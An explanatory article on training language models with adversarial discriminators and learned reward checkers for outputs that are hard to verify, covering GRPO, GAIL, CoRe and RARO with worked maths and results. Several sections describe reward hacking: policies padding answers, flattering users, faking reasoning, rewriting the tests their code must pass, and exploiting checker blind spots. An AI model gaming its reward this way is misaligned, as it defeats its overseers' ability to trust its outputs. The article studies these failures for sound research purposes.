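# Adversarial discriminators as overseers of reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify outputs

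## Rewarding outputs that cannot be fully checked

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or program gives it a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use this method after a first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Every output needs a score, which is easy to supply for a sum or a short program. It is much harder to score a research plan, a short story or a long proof, because whoever sets the reward may have no reliable and affordable way to tell good work from bad.

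One way to reward outputs that cannot be fully checked is to train a second model to score them, and to keep training it. This model, an *adversarial discriminator*, learns to tell good outputs from bad ones, or reference outputs from those of the *policy*, the model being rewarded. Meanwhile, the policy learns to produce outputs that the discriminator scores higher. The *overseer* is the person or organisation that sets the reward, together with any models and tools that help it judge. A *checker* is any learned model whose score serves as the policy's reward, so an adversarial discriminator is one kind of checker.

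### From scores to a changed policy

Much recent work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO, the policy answers each question several times. The answers differ because a language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a range of likely ones. DeepSeek used GRPO to train a reasoning model called R1-Zero, with 16 answers to each question and 32 questions at every step (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

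Each answer $o_i$ receives a score $r_i$, and GRPO converts the score into an *advantage* by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the four and lowers that of the twelve. In full, it adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise the average, over many questions $q$, of

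$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability the current policy gives to answer $o_i$, divided by the probability the policy gave it when producing that answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update.

GRPO compares each answer's score only with the others in its group. Adding ten points to every score would therefore change nothing, and if all sixteen answers score the same, the policy learns nothing from them. This suits learned checkers, as *DeepSeekMath* notes, because developers typically train them on comparisons between answers to the same question. GRPO also uses less memory than the older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes its baseline from a separate model that predicts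 the reward and is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't have to store the extra set of weights, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

The last term of the objective is the *KL penalty*. It compares the policy with a *reference model*, usually the policy before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so the policy should move away from the reference model only where the gain in score outweighs the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* describes a penalty of this sort as the standard protection against over-optimizing a learned checker, and used a $\beta$ of 0.04. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues set it at 0.001 and replaced the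 reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over a run of 10,400 steps.

### Verifiers and learned checkers

R1-Zero could have that freedom partly because its scores came from fixed rules. In mathematics, a program compared the policy's final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, software ran the policy's code against prepared test cases. A program that checks correctness this way is a *verifier*, and researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With this method, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

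A verifier can still miss what the overseer cares about. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that a model can reach the right answer through bad logic or through errors that cancel out. Many theorems also have no final number to compare. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness was too difficult to determine. Policies can also exploit verifiers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey cases in which models guess an answer and make up the reasoning, or rewrite the tests that their code should pass.

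A learned checker extends reinforcement learning to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier. Developers usually gather pairs of answers to the same prompt, label the better one in each pair, and train a model to give it the higher score. For the full R1 model, which followed R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues trained a helpfulness checker on 66,000 such pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled the pairs by comparing each one four times with the answers in random order. The team kept only pairs in which one answer was clearly preferred, and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the checker would not simply reward length.

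The resulting checker can score a poem or a letter of complaint as easily as a recipe. But its score is a prediction of someone's judgment, here another model's, so it can be wrong either because that judgment is mistaken or because the prediction doesn't match it.

### Three ways an output can be hard to verify

An output is *hard to verify* when the overseer cannot reliably tell whether it is good without excessive effort or expense. This can happen for very different reasons.

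Experts can judge some outputs well, but grading enough of them for training would take too much expert time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI safety research project. An expert can grade such a plan, but training directly on an expert's grades took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. At half an hour each, one expert would need 50,000 hours to grade them, or about twenty-five years of full-time work. Ye and Benton used a stronger language model in place of the expert.

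In other cases, no available judge can tell whether the output is correct, however long they look. For example, an overseer may have to judge a forty-page argument in a branch of mathematics it has never mastered. Every step may look plausible even if one is false, and rereading the argument will not help much. A language model may not do any better. Shao and colleagues report that models trained only on final answers often accept invalid proofs, including some with obvious flaws. Whether an output can be checked also depends on which judges are available. An overseer can grade a proof from a mathematical olympiad, at some expense, if it has mathematicians on staff, but not otherwise.

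Some outputs also lack the information needed to judge them. For example, a user might ask for an original picture, and the policy might copy one, with small changes, from a source the judge has never seen. The judge cannot tell from the picture alone where it came from, no matter how long or how skillfully it examines it.

A single output can present all of these difficulties. The research plan takes time to read, its reader may be unable to predict whether the experiment would work, and the text may not reveal that the policy copied the idea from an unpublished proposal. It still helps to distinguish the difficulties because they call for different remedies. If the problem is the expert's time, a faster imitation of the expert may be enough. But it wouldn't help with the argument that the expert cannot follow, and even a brilliant judge would need more evidence to assess the picture.

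### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

When outputs are hard to verify, for whatever reason, training relies on a substitute for the true objective. Wang and colleagues write the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, and the score used in training as $\tilde r(x,y)$. They call the difference, $\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, the *proxy gap*. Early in training, outputs with high scores tend to be good. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including outputs unlike those the checker learned from, and these can score well without being good. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

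*Reward hacking* means gaining a high score by a route that does not do the task as intended. A policy may pad its answers because the checker favours length, or agree with whatever the user seems to believe. *Over-optimisation* is a stage of training: the one at which the checker's score still rises while true quality falls. The two often go together, but they can separate. Imagine a policy that pads its answers while also getting more of its facts right. It is hacking the reward, in part, and its answers may still be improving overall. (Some researchers use "reward hacking" more strictly, for cases where pursuing the imperfect score lowers the expected true reward. On that usage the padded but improving policy would not count.)

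An overseer needs a measure besides the checker's score to notice over-optimisation, because that score keeps going up. When Guo and colleagues trained a policy against their helpfulness checker, the reward rose while the policy's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. Ye and Benton, who could consult their stand-in expert, saw over-optimisation begin within a few hundred steps.

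The KL penalty slows all this down, but it penalizes distance from the reference model regardless of direction, so it discourages a move towards better proofs as much as an equally large move towards padding. With a high $\beta$ the policy learns little of either, and with a low $\beta$ the outcome depends almost entirely on the checker.

### Why DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues gave two reasons for using no learned checker in R1-Zero's training. They had observed that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and they added that retraining such models takes substantial computing power and complicates the whole process. The second reason matters because retraining is the natural way to fix reward hacking. If the policy exploits a weakness in the checker, the overseer can collect the offending outputs,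 label them correctly and retrain the checker, repeating the process for each new weakness.

The decision applied to reasoning tasks, where verifiers were available and a learned checker was less useful. The full R1 did train against learned checkers on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because the team found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), learned rewards came later because they became feasible only once earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Guo and colleagues called large-scale reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where no dependable reward was available.

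DeepSeek had tried the repair a year earlier. *DeepSeekMath* includes an iterative version of GRPO that retrains the checker on the policy's newest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Two rounds of this improved results on two mathematics benchmarks, the first round more than the second. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because these problems already had a verifier, a rule that judged whether answers were correct, and the checker's training labels depended on it.

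The same laboratory later went back to learned rewards for the proofs it had left out of R1. The "verifier" in Shao and colleagues' system is a learned checker, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematical experts graded the first training proofs. The team then alternated between training the policy on the checker's scores and training the checker on new proofs from the stronger policy. Using a great deal of computation on each problem, the final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts assessed those solutions, so they are better evidence than the team's in-house comparison with rival models, which the checker graded. A learned reward can therefore support serious training in at least one hard domain. However, proofs may be a favourable case. Shao and colleagues observe that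 confirming a fault someone has already pointed out is easier than finding one, and it is doubtful that the same holds for a short story.

Ye and Benton tried to reduce the amount of expert judgment that training requires. They paused training at intervals, collected new written feedback on the policy's current outputs, updated the checker and resumed training. With a checker fine-tuned this way, the policy did as well on research plans as it did when trained directly on the expert's grades, and it needed a tenth as many expert samples. The right judgment was always available in this experiment because the stand-in expert was a stronger model than the policy, but an overseer judging the forty-page argument has no such expert to consult.

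In both projects the checker kept learning alongside the policy, which suggests a reply to DeepSeek's worry about hacking. A policy can search for weaknesses in a fixed checker throughout training. If the checker trains just as hard on the policy's latest outputs, it may correct each weakness soon after it appears. This reply assumes that the checker is as able as the policy, has the same relevant information about the output and keeps up with it during training, and that somebody can supply correct labels. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle on shared blind spots. It therefore remains unclear whether training the checker as hard as the policy is enough to make its score trustworthy.

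## What an adversarial discriminator rewards

Training two models against each other comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one neural network, the *generator*, to turn random noise into pictures of handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects, and a second, the discriminator, to tell those pictures from real ones. They compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. They also worked out what a perfect discriminator would compute, and the result applies almost unchanged to a policy that writes text.

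### The best possible discriminator

Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the reference source (a set of photographs, say, or an expert) produces an output $y$, and $q(y)$ for the probability that the generator or policy produces it. The discriminator returns a number $D(y)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that $y$ came from the reference. The two networks play this game:

$$\min_{q}\,\max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log(1-D(y))]$$

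The first term, an average over reference outputs, is largest when the discriminator gives them values near 1. The second, an average over generated outputs, is largest when the discriminator gives them values near 0. The discriminator is trained to raise the sum of the two terms, and the generator is trained to lower it. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing outputs that the discriminator misclassifies as reference outputs.

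For a fixed generator, the best discriminator follows from a line of calculus. Each output contributes $p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log(1-D(y))$ to the sum, which is largest at

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}$$

Suppose a certain picture makes up 3% of the reference set and 1% of the generator's output. In an even mixture of the two, three of every four copies are real, so the best estimate is 0.75. Dividing $D^*$ by $1-D^*$ gives the odds, $p/q$, and the logarithm of the odds is

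$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

These log-odds are positive for outputs that the reference produces more often than the policy, negative for outputs that the policy produces more often, and zero where the two agree. (All logarithms here are natural.)

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against an optimal discriminator, the generator's loss reaches its minimum only when $q$ equals $p$. At that point $D$ is 1/2 for every output, so the discriminator does no better than chance. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. Training the discriminator that far each time would take too much computation and cause overfitting on a finite dataset, so in their experiments they alternated single training steps for the two networks. A real discriminator therefore only approximates $\log(p/q)$.

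### From classifier to reward

The original generator improved by calculating how a small change in each pixel would change the discriminator's estimate. A policy that picks words cannot do this, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each finished output.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) used a discriminator to supply that score. GAIL trains a policy to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour. The policy controls a simulated body, observing a state and choosing an action at each moment. The discriminator receives one state and action at a time and estimates whether the expert or the policy produced them. Each round of training runs the policy, updates the discriminator on the new behaviour and the expert's, then updates the policy using the discriminator's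 output as its reward. Ideally, the policy ends up reaching each state, and taking each action there, as often as the expert does.

Ho and Ermon defined $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the policy produced the behaviour, and had the policy minimise $\log D$. With the best discriminator, the reward is then $\log(1+p/q)$, which is never negative but still rises with $p/q$. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) returned to the usual definition of $D$ and used the log-odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, as the reward, so the best discriminator gives a reward of exactly $\log(p/q)$.

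That reward splits into $\log p - \log q$. The first term favours actions the expert takes often, and the second favours actions the policy takes rarely, which keeps the policy from settling on the expert's single most common action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore treats the log-odds as an entropy-regularised reward, where entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are.

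Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure move about. On the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few recordings. On the humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning, which trains the policy directly to predict the expert's next action, never got above 60%. (Cloning did better on one task, a robot arm, where it needed fewer recordings.)

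These figures measure performance on each task's true objective, which GAIL never used in training. But Ho and Ermon trained their experts on that same objective, so a faithful copy would also score well on it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the rewards GAIL learns may not correspond to any true reward, even though they help match the expert's behaviour.

### Comparing answers in pairs

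For text, a discriminator can train on pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$, one answer $y_E$ comes from the expert, which may be a stronger language model, and another, $y_P$, comes from the policy. The discriminator gives each a score $r$, which can be any number, and training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_E) - r(x,y_P)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that $y_E$ is the expert's answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparisons. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) got better results with this form than with a discriminator trained to classify each answer separately. The critic in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also makes a relative judgment.

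The pairwise score measures the same thing as the log-odds. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

provided that both sides give every possible answer some probability. The constant $c(x)$ can differ between prompts but is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it has no effect under GRPO. Strictly, $q$ describes whatever supplies the discriminator's negatives, so if developers mix in the policy's older answers, $q$ becomes that mixture.

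### An example with two kinds of answer

Ma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a prompt that has two kinds of answer, A and B. The expert gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the policy does the reverse.

If we draw one answer from the expert and one from the policy, the expert gives A and the policy gives B in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8). The reverse happens in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In the remaining 32%, both give the same kind of answer, so those pairs provide no information about how to score A relative to B. When the answers differ, the expert's answer is therefore A sixteen times as often as it is B. Those odds correspond to a score gap of $\log 16$, about 2.77. The ratio formula gives the same gap, with a score of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about +1.39, for A and about −1.39 for B.

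Training on this reward makes A more common, and the reward changes as it does:

| Policy's probability of A | Score of A | Score of B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +1.39 | −1.39 | +2.77 |
| 0.50 | +0.47 | −0.92 | +1.39 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.17 | +1.39 | −1.56 |

The gap closes as the policy approaches the expert's proportions. If the policy overshoots and gives A 95% of the time, B scores higher and training pushes the policy back.

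GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, so when a group has only two kinds of answer, a small gap between their scores moves the policy as much as a large one. Small errors in the discriminator's scores can then have a large effect close to the match, where the true gap is nearly zero.

### Likeness and correctness

The reward $\log(p/q)$ does not depend on whether an answer is correct. Suppose that A is correct and B is a mistake that the expert makes one time in five. A policy that makes it one time in twenty is better than the expert, but the last row of the table shows that the mistake scores +1.39 and the correct answer −0.17, so training makes the mistake more frequent. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) makes the related point that matching the expert in GAIL does not guarantee that the expert's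 own behaviour is the best under the discriminator's reward.

In an early experiment, a language model learned to make its answers resemble the reference answers without learning to make them correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, trained GPT-2 (only 124 million parameters) to answer questions about a passage. The discriminator compared the model's answers with the short ones in a standard dataset. The model learned to write answers of a few words but not to pick the right words, and some of its answers were repetitive.

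The wrong answers are partly due to the use of GPT-2, which Zhang and colleagues had not expected to answer accurately. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy sometimes produces, and this policy may have produced very few correct ones. The experiment shows that a policy can learn the form of the reference answers while still getting the content wrong, but it doesn't show that a discriminator can never teach correctness.

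### The limit set by the expert

The reward may also penalize a policy for improving on the expert's usual answer. Suppose an expert proves a certain kind of inequality by a long calculation 95% of the time and by a two-line argument 5% of the time. The short argument always works, and the policy learns to use it in half its answers. The short proof then scores $\log(0.05/0.5)$, about −2.3, while the long calculation scores $\log(0.95/0.5)$, about +0.64. This trains the policy to use the short proof less often, even if the overseer prefers it.

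For an answer that the expert never gives, $p$ is zero and the ideal score falls without limit. Real discriminators usually penalize such answers less, because long answers almost never occur twice and the network has to score each one by features it shares with others. A new proof might score well if it justified every step the way the expert does. That score would come from the resemblance, because the discriminator has had no examples from which to learn whether the new idea is sound.

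Some older methods reward a policy for outperforming the expert. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with one in which the designer lists a few quantities that might make up the true cost, and the policy trains to minimize the largest amount by which it exceeds the expert on any of them. That amount can be negative, so a policy that beats the expert on every quantity scores better than one that matches the expert exactly. However, the designer has to choose the right quantities, and on a simulated four-legged walker this method produced policies that did worse than choosing actions at random. GAIL lets the discriminator use any difference between expert and policy, which makes exact imitation possible but also makes it the training goal, even when the policy could do better than the expert.

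A small model learning from a much stronger one can improve for a long time before it reaches this limit. The limit is more serious when the goal is work that no available expert can produce, which includes some of the outputs that are hardest to verify.

### Separation by an irrelevant mark

The discriminator is trained to tell the expert's answers from the policy's, and it can use any difference between them. If the expert's answers run to 200 words and the policy's to 400, length alone identifies almost every answer, and checking the argument would add little. Phrasing can work just as well. If 90% of the expert's answers begin by restating the question and only 10% of the policy's do, opening this way raises the log-odds that an answer is the expert's by $\log 9$, about 2.2, regardless of the rest of the answer.

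Continued training partly fixes this. Once the policy restates the question as often as the expert, the discriminator can no longer use that habit to tell them apart and has to rely on something else. In the ideal game, this continues until no difference remains, including in how often the answers are wrong. Real training stops well before that, and the easiest differences to learn may have nothing to do with quality. The policy may also be unable to remove some differences. For example, a small video generator could leave faint traces in every frame, and the discriminator could keep using them until training ends.

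### CoRe: real examples of low quality

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) address this problem for video generation in *CORE*. They argue that a discriminator trained only on real and generated videos learns "realness". It can rely on traces that make no difference to a viewer, and the generator then learns to make videos that look real rather than good videos. Their method, CoRe, adds a third group of examples: real videos of low quality, such as ones with no movement or unstable movement. Because these are as real as the good videos, the discriminator has to use something other than realness to score them lower.

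Write $y^+$ for a good real video, $\hat y$ for a generated one and $y^-$ for a real one of low quality. The checker's loss is the sum of two Bradley–Terry comparisons:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(r(y^+)-r(\hat y))\big] + 0.5\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))\big]$$

The first comparison is the usual one between reference and policy. The second has half the weight and trains the checker to rank good real videos above bad ones, using labels from an existing set of preference pairs. No term directly compares generated videos with the bad real ones.

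The second comparison preserves some of the reward signal after the generator has caught up. If the videos are independent draws, the theorem of Ma and colleagues still applies, but the negatives are now a mixture of two parts generated video to one part low-quality video. Suppose that 80% of good videos contain movement, that 20% of low-quality ones do, and that the generator has already reached 80%. Then 60% of the mixture contains movement, so a video with movement scores $\log(0.8/0.6)$, about +0.29, and a static one scores $\log(0.2/0.4)$, about −0.69. The gap is 0.98, whereas an ordinary discriminator would give none. This fits Su and colleagues' argument that the low-quality examples keep the checker informative after generated videos become hard to tell from real ones.

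The generator uses only part of this signal. Its loss compares the score of each generated video with that of the good real video for the same prompt, and the difference stops affecting the loss once the generated video scores as high. Two more terms keep the generator near real data. One pulls the internal features of a generated video towards those of the matching real video, and the other continues ordinary training on real videos. The checker takes five to ten training steps for each generator step.

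Su and colleagues tested CoRe on Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they first trained the model against a frozen checker, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of how many videos contain real movement fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. With CoRe, the model's total on VBench, a suite of automatic tests of video quality, rose from 83.96 before training to 84.92, and its total on the newer VBench-2.0 rose from 56.3 to 58.03. Both totals were the highest in the comparison, by narrow margins.

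These gains are hard to attribute to the low-quality examples, because Su and colleagues report no run that removes only those examples. In other runs, the checker kept training, but the generator aimed for a fixed score and its objective had no feature-matching term. The movement score rose at first, then fell below 20 out of 100 as the videos became nearly static. Su and colleagues say CoRe differs from these versions only in the generator's objective, so these runs apparently used the low-quality examples too, and the videos still deteriorated.

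The feature-matching term, by contrast, raised the movement measure by 12 to 15 points, because the generator copied the motion of the matching real video. The size of the final improvement is also uncertain, since CoRe scored 86.7 for movement in the main results but 81.9 and 84.7 in the appendix's two runs of the full method. The case for adding bad real examples therefore depends more on reasoning than on measurements.

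### Expert from policy, hacked from honest, faulty from sound

CoRe's checker has to separate good from bad as well as real from generated. Checkers for language models also differ in which outputs they learn to separate, so a high score means different things from different checkers.

Separating an expert's outputs from the policy's requires no judgment of quality, because the label is the output's source, which is always known. This makes the method very attractive for hard-to-verify outputs, where quality labels are scarce. However, the resulting reward measures only resemblance to the expert's outputs, which limits its usefulness.

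A checker can instead separate hacked outputs from honest ones, as a grader trained to detect reward hacking does. Both groups may come from the same policy, so outputs can no longer be labeled by their source, and somebody has to know which ones gained their score by a trick. A good score from such a checker means an output does not resemble the hacks in the checker's training data, so a dull but honest essay would pass.

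A discriminator trained to separate faulty outputs from sound ones comes closest to what the overseer wants. One example is the proof checker that Shao and colleagues first trained on mathematicians' grades. It scores a proof regardless of who wrote it, so an argument that no expert has used can earn full marks if the checker judges it correctly. But training such a discriminator requires labels of which outputs are sound, and the overseer lacks those for the forty-page argument in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

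The ideal reward is $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the expert's probability of producing an output and $q$ is the policy's, only if the discriminator is trained to separate expert from policy. A classifier trained on labels of soundness estimates the odds that a given output is sound, which don't depend on how often the policy produces it. If output A is always sound and output B is always faulty, A keeps its advantage whether the policy gives it 80% or 95% of the time. The policy can therefore keep improving after it passes the expert, but it can also keep getting worse if the labels are wrong. If graders accept a certain fallacy 95% of the time, an ideal classifier would score it at $\log 19$, about +2.9, and training would make the fallacy more common.

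## Training language models against a discriminator of expert answers

Two recent methods for language models, RARO and GAD, use a discriminator that learns only from whether an answer came from the expert or the policy. A third, VARL, combines such a discriminator with a verifier. Their results differ in whether the policy learned to give correct answers or only to resemble the expert.

### One training step of RARO

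Locke Cai, Max Ryabinin and Ivan Provilkov presented RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) in *Escaping the Verifier* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They wanted to use only questions and an expert's final answers to teach a model to reason in writing before it answers. Standard fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the expert's answer, suits this goal poorly because the model could reach the same answer through countless chains of reasoning. Calculating the answer's total probability would mean adding up the contributions of all those chains. With reinforcement learning, the model only has to try some chains and receive a score for the answers they lead to.

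The score comes from a *critic*, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The policy and the critic are one language model with one set of weights, and the prompt determines which role it plays.

In each step, the policy answers every question in a batch 16 times. The critic then receives the question and two unlabelled answers, the expert's and one of the policy's, without the policy's reasoning. It picks one of them or declares a tie, which gives the policy its reward:

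$$R_{\text{policy}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the critic picks the policy's answer}\\ \tau_{\text{pol}} & \text{if it declares a tie}\\ 0 & \text{if it picks the expert's answer}\end{cases}$$

The critic trains on a batch of pairs of its own. Half of them are new, and half come from a *replay buffer*, a store of all the pairs from earlier steps. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{critic}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the critic picks the expert's answer}\\ \tau_{\text{crit}} & \text{if it declares a tie}\\ 0 & \text{if it picks the policy's answer}\end{cases}$$

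On mathematical tasks, the team set $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ to 0.6 and $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ to 0.55. A single GRPO update then trains the shared weights on both kinds of output. On the harder of the two mathematical tasks, the critic's part of the objective had eight times the weight of the policy's. RARO also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences in score are not magnified.

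The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, but its prompt for mathematics is to choose the correct one. In one example from the paper, the critic was given two values for a double integral, computed the integral itself, got π, and picked the answer that matched. So a discriminator trained only on the source of an answer can end up checking whether the answer is correct. When both answers contain only a final result, such as "y = x", they have almost no style to compare. The expert's result is also correct in these datasets, so solving the problem is the most reliable way to identify it.

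### Ties and replay

The simplest version of RARO would have the critic judge one answer at a time and label it "expert" or "policy". This becomes unstable as the policy improves, because the critic can only guess once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's. If the policy gives sixteen equally good answers, a guessing critic labels about eight of them "expert", and GRPO then makes those eight more likely and the other eight less likely. In experiments, the policy's reward varied far more during training with a critic that judged single answers than with one that judged pairs.

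Showing the critic both answers lets it compare them, but if both are correct, it still has to guess unless it can declare a tie. If it declares a tie for all sixteen answers, each scores 0.6, and equal scores leave the policy unchanged. The critic earns 0.55 for a tie and an average of 0.5 for guessing, so it maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie whenever its confidence about which answer is the expert's is below 55%.

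After about 150 steps, the critic was declaring ties in around 70% of its verdicts. The smallest policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 41% of the test problems right by the end of training on DeepMath, the harder mathematical task. Unless it did far better on its training problems, many of these ties probably went to wrong answers that the critic could not distinguish from right ones. Right and wrong answers score the same when they tie, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them.

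The replay buffer addresses another kind of instability. Without it, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones after the critic had forgotten them. The critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and in the end it declared nothing but ties, which stopped the policy from learning. With half of its pairs coming from the whole history of training, the critic keeps practising on tricks that the policy has dropped for the moment. (The persistent negatives of Ma and colleagues are another way to keep old answers in the discriminator's training.)

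The team measured what each component adds by removing it and retraining the smallest model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without ties, to 36.9% with single answers, and to 35.4% without replay. When the critic had to give its verdict without reasoning first, it always declared a tie, and accuracy was 35.9%, about the same as after fine-tuning on the expert's answers. Each of these figures has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point loss without ties could be due to chance. The losses from removing replay or reasoning are about twice as large and less likely to be.

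### How close RARO comes to a true verifier

*Escaping the Verifier* reports results on three tasks. In the first, Countdown, the policy combines four whole numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model, supplied the expert answers. The second, DeepMath, is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known final answers. For both tasks, the team could train another policy with a true verifier and measure how much worse RARO performs without one. The third task is writing poems, and GPT-5 judged whether the policy's poem was better than a human poet's.

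| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Best rival without a verifier | RARO | True verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B (win rate) | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |

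All figures are percentages, and "B" stands for billions of parameters. The paper's headline gains for RARO over the best baseline are 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. On Countdown and poetry, the best baseline was fine-tuning. On DeepMath, it was a method that rewards the policy's reasoning for raising the probability the policy assigns to the expert's answer.

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that the verifier produced on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% on DeepMath, depending on model size. One likely reason is that the critic can check a Countdown answer with a few sums, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a discriminator falls further behind a verifier as checking gets harder. This matters because discriminators are used when answers are hard to check.

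The Countdown policy also learned a search method that does not appear in the expert answers. It tried one combination after another, noted whether each result was too high or too low, and backtracked. In one example it found $48/(19-(11+6))$ on its twentieth attempt. When allowed twice as much reasoning as in training, it reached 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%. The critic never received this reasoning, so the search must have developed because it led to answers that earned a higher reward.

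These are good tests of the method because a program compared the final answers with the truth. If the policy had learned to mislead the critic with wrong answers, its accuracy would have suffered. However, the experiments withheld only the verifier from training. Every pair still contained the true answer, unlabeled, so when the two answers disagreed, the critic only had to decide which was wrong. Even a mediocre critic can then supply a useful reward. For example, if it declares a tie whenever the answers agree and otherwise identifies the expert's answer 60% of the time, the policy earns an average of 0.6 for a right answer and 0.4 for a wrong one. Disagreement between two research plans or two short stories is much less informative because both can be good. An overseer of hard-to-verify work may also be unable to confirm that the expert's answers are right.

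The critic is also useful after training. The team ran knockout tournaments in which the critic compared pairs of the policy's own answers. With 16 answers per tournament, the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from about 58% to 68.4%. The critic can therefore tell some right answers from wrong ones even when neither comes from the expert. The original model also gained 6.6 points in tournaments with the same settings, so training the critic may explain only part of the improvement.

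Training with RARO takes longer than training with a verifier. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO also needed more steps on Countdown because the critic's judgments are of little use until it has been trained. The experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### GAD and the frozen discriminator

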